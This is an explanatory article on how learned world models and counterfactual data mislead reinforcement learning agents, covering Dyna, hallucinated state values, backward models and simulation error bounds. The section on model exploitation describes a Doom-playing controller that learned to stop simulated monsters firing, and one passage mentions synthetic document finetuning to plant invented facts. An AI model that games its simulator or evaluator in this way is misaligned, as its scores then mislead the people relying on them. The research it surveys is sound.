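# Learning from outcomes that never happened: how simulated and counterfactual data distort predictive models and policies

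## What it means to learn from outcomes that never happened

Many AI systems learn partly from outcomes that nobody observed. For example, a robot might have to learn its way around a building. Driving the real corridors is slow, so engineers train a neural network on recordings of earlier drives to predict what follows each movement, then let the robot practise in a simulation built from those predictions. Sometimes the network wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a wall. The robot then collects a simulated reward on the far side and learns a shortcut that doesn't exist.

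In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) study this kind of error in simulators for two simple navigation tasks. Their examples include a wall dissolving and an agent passing through a wall. Such a prediction can look statistically ordinary, and the simulator bases its next prediction on it, so errors accumulate. In one maze, the simulated agent had drifted by the seventeenth step into an area the agent never actually visits.

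Simulated practice can still improve a policy. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a two-armed robot learned from a few demonstrations and then practised in a learned simulator, which raised its average success rate on four real tasks by 20 percentage points. Practice in a version of the simulator without the paper's correction for physical dynamics still raised it by 8 points.

### States, actions and values

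Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by reward instead of by correct answers. At each step, the agent is in a state s (for the robot, its position), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. A policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after one step of delay and 8.1 after two. The value of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

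Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates the action values of the best possible policy from one step of experience at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The update's target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the update moves the old estimate towards the target. Because the target includes an estimate of the value of s′, the update moves one estimate towards another, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the effect of a distant reward spread back through the states that lead to it, but errors can spread the same way.

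Suppose the robot is in cell A of a maze. A wall separates A from cell B on the right, and the goal, which has a reward of 10, is one step beyond B. The only route from A to the goal goes down and around and takes eight steps, so going down is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78. Going right wastes a step because the robot bumps into the wall and stays in A, so the true value of going right is 0.9 × 4.78, or about 4.30.

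Suppose the robot's current estimate for going right is 4.00 and the learning rate is 0.5. The robot tries to go right, bumps, and gets no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 4.78 = 4.30, so the estimate moves halfway there, to 4.15.

### Mixing real and simulated steps

The standard way of adding simulated steps to real ones goes back to 1990, when Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a family of systems that he called Dyna. A Dyna agent learns a world model as it goes. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define this as a learned system that predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward from the current state and action. The Q-learning version, which Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*,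 set out line by line, runs in a loop:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and observes the reward and the next state.
2. It applies the Q-learning update to that step.
3. It updates the world model with the same step.
4. It picks a state it has seen before and an action, obtains a predicted reward and next state from the world model, and applies the Q-learning update to the prediction.
5. It repeats the simulated update a fixed number of times, then acts again.

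A sequence of such steps, real or simulated, is a rollout.

Sutton tested an early version of Dyna on a maze of six by nine cells, with 0, 10 or 100 simulated steps for each real one. With 100, the system had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Kaelbling and colleagues (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared the methods on another maze, where Dyna needed 62,000 real steps and plain Q-learning needed 531,000. Dyna used more computation, making about 3.06 million updates compared with 531,000 for Q-learning. That trade is well worth making when real steps are hard to obtain and computation is plentiful.

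Those systems stored their world model in a table, which can describe a small, unchanging maze perfectly. A robot's camera images don't fit in a table, so its engineers use a neural network, which generalizes from its training data to new situations. Suppose the network wrongly predicts that going right from A leads to B, when it actually leads into a wall. B's value is correctly set at 10, since the goal is one step away. The simulated target is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate for going right rises from 4.15 to 6.58. That is higher than the 4.78 for the real route, so the robot goes right.

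The next real bump lowers the inflated estimate only from 6.58 to 6.25, because the robot is still in A, where that estimate is now the highest, so the target is 0.9 × 6.58 = 5.92. It takes seven bumps before going down looks better again, assuming no further simulated crossings in between. Each bump also goes into the world model's training data. A table would store the bump and never predict the crossing again, but a network may need many examples. Until it has them, ten simulated steps for every real one can raise the estimate faster than the bumps lower it.

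A robot can also use a world model only to compare possible moves before it makes one. A wrong prediction then leads to a bad move. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with learning from simulated experience, which carries prediction errors into the values and the policy, where they remain after the simulation ends.

In the maze, only the link from A to B is false. World models can also generate hallucinated states, which the real environment rarely or never reaches, so real experience hardly trains their values. A policy that trains long enough inside a model may find and exploit the model's flaws, a risk that *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) raises for robots.

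### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The robot can test a prediction by hitting the wall. Much of the data behind AI systems instead records actions that people chose for reasons the data leave out, so what followed an action in the records may differ from what the action causes.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give the example of a clinic with two treatments. A patient's age, U, is uniformly distributed on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient recovers under treatment 0 if U is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if U is below 0.4 − η. With η = 0.1, the second threshold is 0.3, so everyone who recovers under treatment 1 would also recover under treatment 0.

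An analyst who sees only treatments and recoveries finds the opposite. Of the patients on treatment 1, 37.5 percent recovered. None of the patients on treatment 0 did, because only the oldest patients received it. These are observational figures, P(recovery | treatment). An intervention sets the treatment regardless of the patient's age, and the probability of recovery under it is written P(recovery | do(treatment)). If the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40 percent would recover, compared with 30 percent if it gave everyone treatment 1.

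A counterfactual question concerns one recorded case. A certain patient received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would she have recovered on treatment 0? To answer, one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and from unobserved noise, together with the probabilities of the noise. In the clinic the noise is U, one equation gives the treatment and another gives recovery. An intervention replaces the treatment equation with a constant and leaves the recovery equation alone. *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists the three steps of a counterfactual calculation:

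- Abduction works out what the record implies about the noise. The patient was on treatment 1, so her U is below 0.8, and she did not recover, so it is at least 0.3.
- Action sets her treatment to 0.
- Prediction runs the equations again. She recovers if her U is below 0.4, which covers one fifth of the range from 0.3 to 0.8.

The answer is 20 percent, but it is only as accurate as the equations used to calculate it. No trial could check it for this patient, who cannot go back and take the other treatment.

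*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions usually concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred. Reinforcement learning researchers use "counterfactual" more loosely. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Rawat (2026) points out that it can refer to what would happen if one deployed a different policy, or to what would have happened to a particular individual under a different action. A trial can answer the policy question. Without one, analysts try to answer it from data that another policy produced, which is called off-policy evaluation. Answering the question about the individual also requires structural equations.

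The second defect in the clinic's records is that they contain no younger patients on treatment 0. This combination lies outside the dataset's support, which is the set of situations and actions for which it contains examples. Recording everyone's age would not help, because there would still be nobody under 0.8 on treatment 0 to compare with. Any estimate for such patients has to come from an assumption. If the clinic acts on that assumption and starts giving treatment 0 to everybody, it also creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A model trained on data where only the oldest patients received treatment 0 now has to predict its effect at every age.

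Robot data have similar gaps. According to *WALL-SS* (2026), operators who record demonstrations typically start from a tidy position, move almost perfectly and keep the recording if the task succeeds. Such recordings suit a robot that learns by imitation, but they are incomplete for a world model, which must also predict what follows a clumsy movement.

### When an unobserved outcome contaminates an estimate

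Contamination here means a wrong change in an estimate about real situations, caused by outcomes that were never observed. In the maze, the estimate for going right was 0.15 away from the truth before the simulated crossing and 2.27 away afterwards, although the real maze had not changed.

Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for test questions that leak into training data. Leaked questions are real and their answers are usually correct, but they make the test score overstate how well the model will do on new questions.

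Random noise is also a different problem. If a sensor reads the reward sometimes too high and sometimes too low, individual updates are wrong, but the errors average out over many readings. More samples from the faulty simulator would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong answer, 9.

Distinguishing contamination from sound generalisation is harder. A network that correctly predicts how the robot will move along a corridor it has never driven also supplies an outcome that nobody observed, and learning would be hopeless without such predictions. An unobserved outcome contaminates an estimate only if it makes the estimate worse. Outside toy mazes, this is hard to check because the true value is seldom known.

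A more practical test is whether real experience can ever correct the estimate. For that to happen, the agent must keep acting in the real environment, its estimates must at some point lead it to try the action, and the result must update the estimate. A system that learns from a fixed set of records does not meet the first condition.

Sutton's experiments with changing mazes show that what an agent learns depends on what it tries. In one, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The Q-learning versions of Dyna still rated the old path highly, so they ran into the block, and they reliably found the other route after about 800 further steps. In a second experiment, he left the old path alone and opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only one of three systems found it. That system added a bonus to the reward for each action, proportional to the square root of the number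 of steps since it had last tried that action in the maze itself. The other two had no reason to leave the old path, which still worked. An agent tends to test estimates that are too high, because it acts on them, and may never test those that are too low. The bonus led to occasional detours, which slightly lowered the system's reward while the maze stayed the same.

### Five kinds of outcome that never happened

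Some predicted outcomes are impossible. In the learned robot simulator of *RoboWorld* (2026), the scene is typically stable until the robot touches an object, which may then disintegrate or morph into an unrealistic shape. Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could have produced from a milder error, in which another action could have produced the predicted state but the agent's action could not. A system trains on impossible outcomes when it applies its ordinary updates to simulated steps that contain them. Real experience can correct the value of the action that seemed to lead to an impossible state, but it can't correct the value of the state itself, because the agent can never reach it.

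Other outcomes are possible but untested, such as the outcome of treatment 0 in a younger patient. They can enter training through the maximum in the Q-learning target, which covers every available action, including those with no example in the data. They can also enter as defaults. In Sutton's Q-learning experiments, the initial world model was set so that an untried action earned nothing and left the state unchanged. Trying the action would begin to correct such a guess, but it may never be tried.

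Engineers can use a causal model to compute what would have happened in a recorded case under a different choice, such as whether a patient who did not recover would have recovered on the other treatment. They then add these computed outcomes to the dataset alongside the real records. A trial can check whether the computed outcomes are right on average, but not whether each one is right.

Some outcomes never happen because someone prevents them. When a driver sees a pedestrian and brakes in time, no crash enters the data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so recorded dangers almost always end safely. Models trained on these records learn that danger ends safely, and the paper reports that existing world models often predict a safe ending even from footage taken shortly before a real accident. Correcting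 this requires records of crashes that did happen, because more of the same careful driving would mostly add more safe endings.

The last kind consists of events invented in text. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of each document, and the basic procedure treats false and true reports the same way. Researchers sometimes use this deliberately in synthetic document finetuning, where they train a model further on generated texts that describe an invented fact as true. Unless the model can look the fact up or otherwise check it against the world, only more text can correct the belief.

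## Values learned from states that do not exist

In the maze, the false prediction led to B, a real cell with a correct value. A world model can also predict a state that doesn't exist. The Q-learning target then uses a value that no real step has trained. That value is the initial estimate or, in a neural network, the result of training on other states.

Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020), in *Hallucinating Value*, proposed that the arbitrary values of nonexistent states explain some of the failures of Dyna agents with imperfect world models. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states hinders learning a good policy. The hypothesis covers all simulated states, including correctly predicted ones, because an ordinary Dyna agent cannot tell which are invented. *Chasing Hallucinated Value*, a master's thesis, addresses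 the same idea. Aminmansour and colleagues later extended the argument to real states that the agent rarely visits, because their values have had too little real training to be reliable.

### BorderWorld

Jafferjee and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the middle and a border of cells that the agent cannot enter. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The state is the agent's position (x, y). Going west lowers x by one almost everywhere, so a neural network trained on the agent's moves will probably learn this as a general rule. It will then wrongly predict that an agent beside the western border can move into the border.

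Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent is in a cell beside the western border, five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1. The reward comes on the fifth step, so the cell is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Going west wastes a step, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59. Suppose also that every estimate started at 1, a common way to make an agent explore. Real experience has since corrected these two estimates, but the border cell's value is still 1 because the agent can never enter it. A simulated step west into that cell therefore has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, one simulated update raises the estimate for going west from 0.59 to about 0.75. That is higher than the 0.66 for heading to the goal, so the agent now prefers to walk into the wall.

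Real steps then spread the error. Suppose further simulated updates have raised the estimate for going west to 0.9. The next cell in is four steps from the goal, so its true value is 0.9³, or 0.73. When the agent really steps west from there, it reaches a cell whose value is now falsely 0.9. The target for that step is therefore 0.81, and going west looks better there too. One cell further in, heading for the goal is worth 0.81 and heading for the border only 0.73, so the agent still heads for the goal. In general, the agent turns towards the border wherever the border is at least two steps nearer than the goal. In a large grid, these cells can form a wide belt.

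Bumping into the wall lowers the estimated value of going west, as it did in the maze. But the border cell keeps its value of 1, so the next simulated step raises the estimate again.

The world model can learn from the bumps, and once it stops predicting the border cell, that cell's value no longer matters. Aminmansour and colleagues think this may eventually happen in a world as simple as BorderWorld, but they don't expect a model of a complex environment to correct all its errors. They also warn that a model may become less accurate in some regions as it improves in others. Invented states with values that are too low are harder to deal with, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct the model.

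### Four ways to use a world model

Whether an agent ever uses the value of an invented state depends on how it turns predictions into updates. Aminmansour and colleagues compare two design choices. One is the direction of the model. A forward or successor model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, while a backward or predecessor model takes a state and the action that led there and predicts where the agent came from. The other choice is how many rewards go into the target. A one-step target contains one reward and then an estimated value. A multi-step target adds up the rewards along a path of n steps and uses an estimated value only at the end:

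r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

The two choices give four variants of Dyna.

| Model and target | What the agent updates | Which state supplies the value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Each state along the simulated path | The next state, which is simulated |
| Forward, multi-step | The real state where the path starts | The simulated state where it ends |
| Backward, one-step | Each simulated predecessor | The state after it, which is real only for the first step back |
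| Backward, multi-step | Each simulated predecessor | The real state where the backward path began |

The forward one-step variant, which includes Sutton's original method, makes the update that sends the BorderWorld agent into the wall. If the simulated path continues from the border cell, however, the agent also updates that cell, and the cell's value may fall after many simulated steps. The forward multi-step variant does not make this correction, because it updates only the real state where the simulated path starts.

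Backward one-step planning can distort the values of real states when it is repeated. From a cell beside the border, the model may invent a predecessor inside the border. The agent then updates the invented cell towards a real value, which does no harm by itself. The next step back may lead to the original cell again, and the agent then updates that real cell towards the invented one's value. Stopping after one backward step prevents this, and Aminmansour and colleagues include this "uniterated" version as a fifth algorithm.

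The paper proposed the fourth variant, multi-step predecessor Dyna. This variant simulates backward from a real state and bases every update target on that state's value, however many steps back the path goes. In the example above, the real state is worth 0.66, so an invented predecessor in the border gets a target of 0.59. The update lowers the predecessor's value from 1 toward that target and doesn't change the estimate for any real state.

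This protects the agent from invented values but not from false links between real states. In the earlier maze, suppose a backward model wrongly predicts that the agent reached B by going right from A. The target for going right from A is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same error the forward model caused.

### What happened in the experiments

Aminmansour and colleagues first tested the algorithms in a BorderWorld of 42 by 42 cells. They stored the values in a table, starting each at 1. Their model was perfect except that it predicted moves from real cells into the border and between border cells. For each real step, the agent made one round of simulated updates covering all four actions. They chose the best learning rate and other settings for each algorithm and averaged the results over 30 runs.

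The three variants that update real states towards simulated ones gained a little reward early, then almost stopped improving. Their value maps were high along the inside of the border, far from the grid's only reward, and the agents walked into the wall. Multi-step predecessor Dyna and the uniterated version earned far more.

A multi-step target can include actions that the current policy would not choose, so the researchers cut each path at the first such action. As a side effect, multi-step predecessor Dyna hardly ever updated the border cells, and their values stayed close to 1. This makes the result more convincing, because the agent did well even with these wrong values. They did no harm as long as the agent never used them in a target for a real state.

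BorderWorld was built to produce the problem, with a planted error and optimistic starting values. For a fairer test, the researchers used three standard tasks: Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; Catcher, where it catches falling objects; and Puddleworld, where it crosses an area while avoiding puddles. They trained neural networks as world models on 100,000 steps from an agent that acted at random half the time. The value estimates were weighted sums of 200 features from another trained network. The weights started at random, so the estimated value of an untrained state could be high or low.

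Multi-step predecessor Dyna did best on all three tasks when the model stayed fixed. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the other three variants did worse than plain Q-learning, which makes the same real updates but no simulated ones, so their simulated updates hurt performance. In Cartpole, only the forward multi-step variant did worse than Q-learning. The researchers suggest that one-step updates are useful there because the pole starts out balanced, and updates close to those good early states reinforce their high values.

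The uniterated version never updates the value of a real state towards that of a simulated one. It did well in Cartpole and Catcher, but in Puddleworld it also performed worse than Q-learning. Aminmansour and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, because the method passes reward information back only one step at a time. Slow learning can't fully explain the result, since plain Q-learning has the same limitation. Something other than invented values must also have made simulated updates harmful in Puddleworld, and part of the multi-step version's advantage there may come from spreading rewards faster.

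Updating the model every 32 steps during the task did not eliminate the problem. Multi-step predecessor Dyna still performed best in Catcher and Puddleworld. In Cartpole the gap narrowed, and the forward one-step variant did well only when it predicted a single step ahead. Continued training generally helped the forward models more than the backward ones and made some backward variants much worse.

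Longer simulated paths spread a reward to more states, but prediction errors build up along them. The algorithms kept a queue of paths and extended the one with the highest priority, which was the size of its last update error multiplied by βⁿ, where n is the number of simulated steps so far. They dropped paths with a priority below a threshold, by default 0.01. With β = 0.5, a path of four simulated steps stays in the queue only if its last update error is at least 0.16. With β = 0, no path gets past its first simulated step, and with β = 1, path length doesn't affect priority. For the fixed models, the best result on each task came from multi-step predecessor Dyna with a β between 0 and 1.

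Another comparison gave each algorithm the same total number of updates. Plain Q-learning performed best because all its updates used real steps, but it needed many more real steps than the Dyna agents did. Among the Dyna variants, multi-step predecessor Dyna and the uniterated version still outperformed the others.

### Is it safer to update an invented state?

The case for backward models predates the hypothesis. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) argued that a bad backward prediction seems less harmful than a bad forward one, because it changes the value of a state that may not exist, while a bad forward prediction damages the value of a real state.

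In a table, a wrong value for an invented state does no harm, because each state has its own entry and the agent never looks that one up. In a neural network, states share weights, so an update to one can change the others. Aminmansour and colleagues reply that an invented state far from anything the agent has seen is like an isolated point at the edge of a graph, which a network with enough capacity can fit without changing the rest of its curve. A target that contradicts the network in the middle of the real data is worse, because the network can fit it only by changing values that were already about right. Such targets are likely when an agent updates a real state towards the value of an invented one.

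The argument therefore depends on having enough capacity. Van Hasselt and colleagues show how badly learning can go without it in an example with two states and a single weight w. The estimated values of states 1 and 2 are w and 2w. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is 0, and the discount factor is 0.99.

Suppose the environment moves to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 with probability 0.2, whatever its current state, and the agent's records have the same proportions. Updates on the recorded steps shrink w towards 0, as they should. But if the agent draws only its starting states from the records, and takes the next states from a model that wrongly gives each a probability of 0.5, the average target from state 1 is 0.99 × 1.5w, or about 1.49w. This is more than the current estimate, w, so the update increases the weight. Updates from state 2 reduce it, but only one in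 five updates starts there. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by about 1.8 percent per update on average, without limit.

Both states in this example are real, and the model's only error is how often it predicts each one. It predicts state 2 more often than the agent updates it, so the value of state 2 rises along with the value of state 1 and isn't corrected often enough. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this kind of learning is stable when the agent replays whole recorded episodes uniformly, but that it can diverge when a learned model supplies the next states. The example also shows the weak point in the case for backward models, because with one shared weight, any update to a fictional state would change the values of both real states.

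Van Hasselt and colleagues also compared the two directions in a grid of four connected rooms, using tabular methods. Agents that planned backward learned faster than those that planned forward. But when moves had predictable results, the forward planner later caught up with an agent that replayed its recorded steps, while the backward planner ended slightly behind. When 20 percent of moves went in a random direction, the forward planner never reached the best policy. The researchers suspect this happened because their forward model drew the reward and the next state independently, so it could combine a reward with the wrong state.

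### Backward models depend on the policy

A likely reason for the backward model's slow finish is that the right answer for a backward model changes as the agent learns. What happens after going west from a given cell is a fact about the grid. Where the agent probably came from also depends on where it tends to go. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, give the relationship between the two:

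P(s | s′, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) d(s) / [ π̄(a | s′) d(s′) ]

The left side is the probability that the agent came from s, given that it took action a and arrived in s′. The first factor on the right is the forward probability, which the environment determines. The other factors depend on the policy: π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in s, d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, and π̄(a | s′) is the probability that a was the action that brought the agent to s′.

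Suppose two cells lead to the same third cell under the same action. If the agent is in the first cell nine times as often as in the second and is equally likely to choose that action in both, a correct backward model gives a 90 percent probability that the agent came from the first cell. If the policy changes so that the agent visits both equally often, the correct probability becomes 50 percent, even though the grid has not changed. A model trained on all the agent's past experience will be slow to reflect this change. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided much of this problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, but they leave open how to define a backward model for a policy that keeps changing.

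Predicting the previous state can also be uncertain where predicting the next one is not. An agent that has just gone west and is now beside the western wall may have come from the cell to the east, or it may have already been beside the wall and bumped into it. A network trained to minimise mean squared error will predict a position between the two cells, which is a state that does not exist.

Whether backward or forward planning works better depends on the problem. Chelu and colleagues tested both on chains of states that narrowed from 500 to 50 to 5 and on chains that widened from 5 to 50 to 500. Backward planning did better in the narrowing chains, where the agent can use what it learns about one late state to update many earlier ones. Forward planning did better in the widening chains, where an early state's value is an average over many possible futures and a single backward update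 accounts for only one. In a separate maze experiment, errors in the model hurt forward planning more, although backward planning also failed when rewards were very noisy.

### Rejecting states that cannot be reached

Another approach keeps the forward model and tries to detect when it generates states that don't exist. An agent can learn from real experience that it never reaches such a state, even though it can't learn the state's value that way. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) use this in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They treat every state a model generates as a target, whether it is the next state in a Dyna update or a distant sub-goal in a plan, and train a second network, the evaluator, to estimate how many steps the agent needs to reach it.

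"Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning" distinguishes targets that no agent could ever reach from those that are out of reach only from the present state. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent must find a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and it cannot drop either one. A grid with no agent in it is impossible. A state without the sword is ordinary at the start of the game, but the agent cannot return to it after picking the sword up. A check on whether a proposed state looks realistic would miss this second kind of target.

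The evaluator learns from the agent's real steps. If D(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to target g, then after a step from s to s′ the update is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

with D(s′, g) set to 0 if s′ is the target and to infinity if the episode has ended somewhere else. For a target that the agent can reach, the estimates settle at the true distance under its policy. For an unreachable one, no step ever ends in a zero, and the estimates keep growing. In practice the evaluator predicts a probability for each distance up to a maximum of 16, so the agent can read off the chance of arriving in one step or in any number below the maximum.

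Training targets are often states that the agent visited in the same episode, but an evaluator trained only on these gets few examples of targets the agent can't reach. Zhao and colleagues took half the targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task and a quarter from the model's own proposals. The targets from other episodes help with temporary obstacles. For example, if the agent picked up a shield first in one episode and a sword first in another, a state with only the shield becomes an example of a target it can no longer reach after taking the sword.

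With the evaluator, Dyna skips a simulated update if the predicted next state is estimated to have less than a 5 percent chance of following in one step. This brought the value estimates closer to the true optimum and improved performance in the sword-and-shield game and in a simpler grid. Zhao and colleagues also trained Skipper, a planner that chooses among proposed sub-goals, on 50 grids and tested it on new ones. About 3 percent of the proposed sub-goals were impossible and about 5 percent were temporarily out of reach. With the evaluator, Skipper pursued such sub-goals less often and did better on the new grids. LEAP, which plans a sequence of sub-goals, is more fragile because one unreachable sub-goal ruins the whole plan. It failed so often on the larger grids that the researchers switched to smaller ones, where the evaluator also helped.

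All of these grids are small enough that the true distances can be calculated. In the only test on a modern system, Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from simulated paths through a compressed representation of its world, and trained it on Atari video games for 100,000 steps. But the gains were negligible. Zhao and colleagues think the representation was still changing too fast for the evaluator to keep up, and they lacked the computing power for longer runs.

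The threshold also rejects real outcomes that are rare. If an action really leads to a crash 2 percent of the time, a well-trained evaluator will reject the simulated crash along with the invented states, and the action will look safer than it is. A filter also can't supply a good prediction where the model has none. The planner in *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) filters out its own invalid predictions but still makes errors of this kind, because it samples only a few predictions for each action and sometimes none is valid. The risk is greatest when training data are scarce.

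An agent can also plan with simulated values and then discard them. The method in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes simulated updates in a temporary copy of the value estimates, takes the first action of the resulting plan and replans at the next step. An agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead can then cycle through the same states, so the method adds occasional random moves to break the loop.

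The simplest safeguard is to replay recorded steps, which always end in real states. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent trained on steps from a learned model. Their replay agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 real steps and was about 25 percent ahead at 100,000. By then it had replayed fewer than a quarter as many steps as SimPLe had simulated. An agent that uses a model only to simulate single steps from states it has already visited may therefore gain little over replay. A model is more useful for situations the records don't cover, but its predictions are also hardest to check there.

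## Policies that exploit errors in a learned model

In BorderWorld, false predictions harmed the agent by distorting its value estimates. They can also cause problems for a policy that uses no value estimates. Suppose engineers try many policies in a simulator and put the one with the highest score on a robot. That policy may be the best, or errors in the simulator may have inflated its score, and the engineers can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in an imperfect model by means that fail in the real environment.

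### Why the search finds the errors

Suppose a robot knows a route worth 7, which its simulator values correctly, and has 10 untried routes, each really worth 5. The simulator's errors on the untried routes are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each untried route then has a 2.3 percent chance of being rated above the known one. The chance that at least one is rated above it is about 21 percent with 10 untried routes and 90 percent with 100.

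The simulator is just as accurate with 100 routes as with 10, but the search has more errors to pick from, and it picks the route that the simulator overrates most. On average, the simulator overrates the best-looking of 100 such routes by about 2.5, although its errors over all 100 average zero. The search has far more candidates when it looks for a policy that makes a choice in every state. Even with only two actions in each of 20 states, there are more than a million policies that always take the same action in the same state.

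Engineers usually train a world model to predict well on average over the recorded states. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because performance depends on the worst error that a policy can find and use. A model can be 99 percent accurate and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. They propose to judge a simulator by the largest gap, over all policies of interest, between a policy's real value and its simulated value:

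max over π of | V(π, real) − V(π, model) |

By this measure, a model may ignore static on a background television, because doing so makes its images less accurate but doesn't change the value of any policy. Dann and colleagues train the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy with the largest gap. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for performance.

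### The game in which the monsters stopped shooting

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) traces the concern that policies exploit model errors to control theory in the 1990s and to papers on "model bias" and "compounding error" from around 2011. "Model exploitation" became a standard term only after *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described an agent that had learned to cheat inside its own simulated game.

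The game, based on the shooter Doom, puts the agent in a room with monsters that shoot fireballs from the far side. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, using an evolutionary search that compared controllers by total survival time. The search didn't estimate state values, so false values like those in BorderWorld can't explain what happened.

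In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. It could also move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller received the predictive network's internal state as an input, so it could learn how its movements changed that state, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory.

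Raising a setting called the temperature made the simulated game more random, and a controller was trained at each of five temperatures.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survived for 210 steps. The result at 0.10 is weak evidence of exploitation, because the simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. The tricks with the fireballs are better evidence.

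More randomness makes such tricks less reliable. With randomness set to 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller trained there did best in the real game. If the researchers had relied on simulated scores alone, they would have chosen 0.10, which did worst of the five settings in the real game, so they needed real scores to find the best setting.

### How errors compound

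Errors build up over a rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second cause of error in video models that simulate robot arms. As the policy learns, its actions drift away from those in the model's training data. In one of the paper's examples, the robot grasps an object in the simulation but misses it in reality.

Jiang and colleagues also tested WMPO, an earlier method that trains robot policies inside a video model. It raised the success rate from 36.4 to 65.4 percent on a set of object-handling tasks, but left it at 13.8 percent on a set of long tasks. They attribute the low rate on long tasks to the video model not being reliable enough over long horizons.

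The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far such errors can go. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over every state and action. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. With a discount factor γ, the effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the value of earning 1 at every step forever. The lemma then limits the error in the value of any policy to

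δ × h × (h − 1)

With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 at a horizon of 10 and 99 at a horizon of 100. The highest possible value at a horizon of 100 is 100, so the second limit excludes almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the original lemma overstates how errors compound. It counts another 1 percent of misplaced probability at each step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap. Each step preserves at least 99 percent of the remaining overlap, so at least 90 percent is left after 10 steps and 37 percent after 100. This gives a lower limit, which is the best possible:

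B = h − h / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

For δ = 0.01, B is about 0.83 at a horizon of 10 and 49.7 at a horizon of 100.

A slight variation on their two-state example reaches the limit. A robot earns 1 per step in a corridor, but at each step it has a 1 percent chance of falling into a pit, where it earns nothing and can't get out. The model leaves out the pit, so over 100 steps the corridor is worth 100 in the model and about 50 in reality.

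If a model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most B, the policy that is optimal in the model can be worse than the best policy in the real environment by at most 2B. This is because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy by up to B and overestimate the value of the policy chosen in training by up to B.

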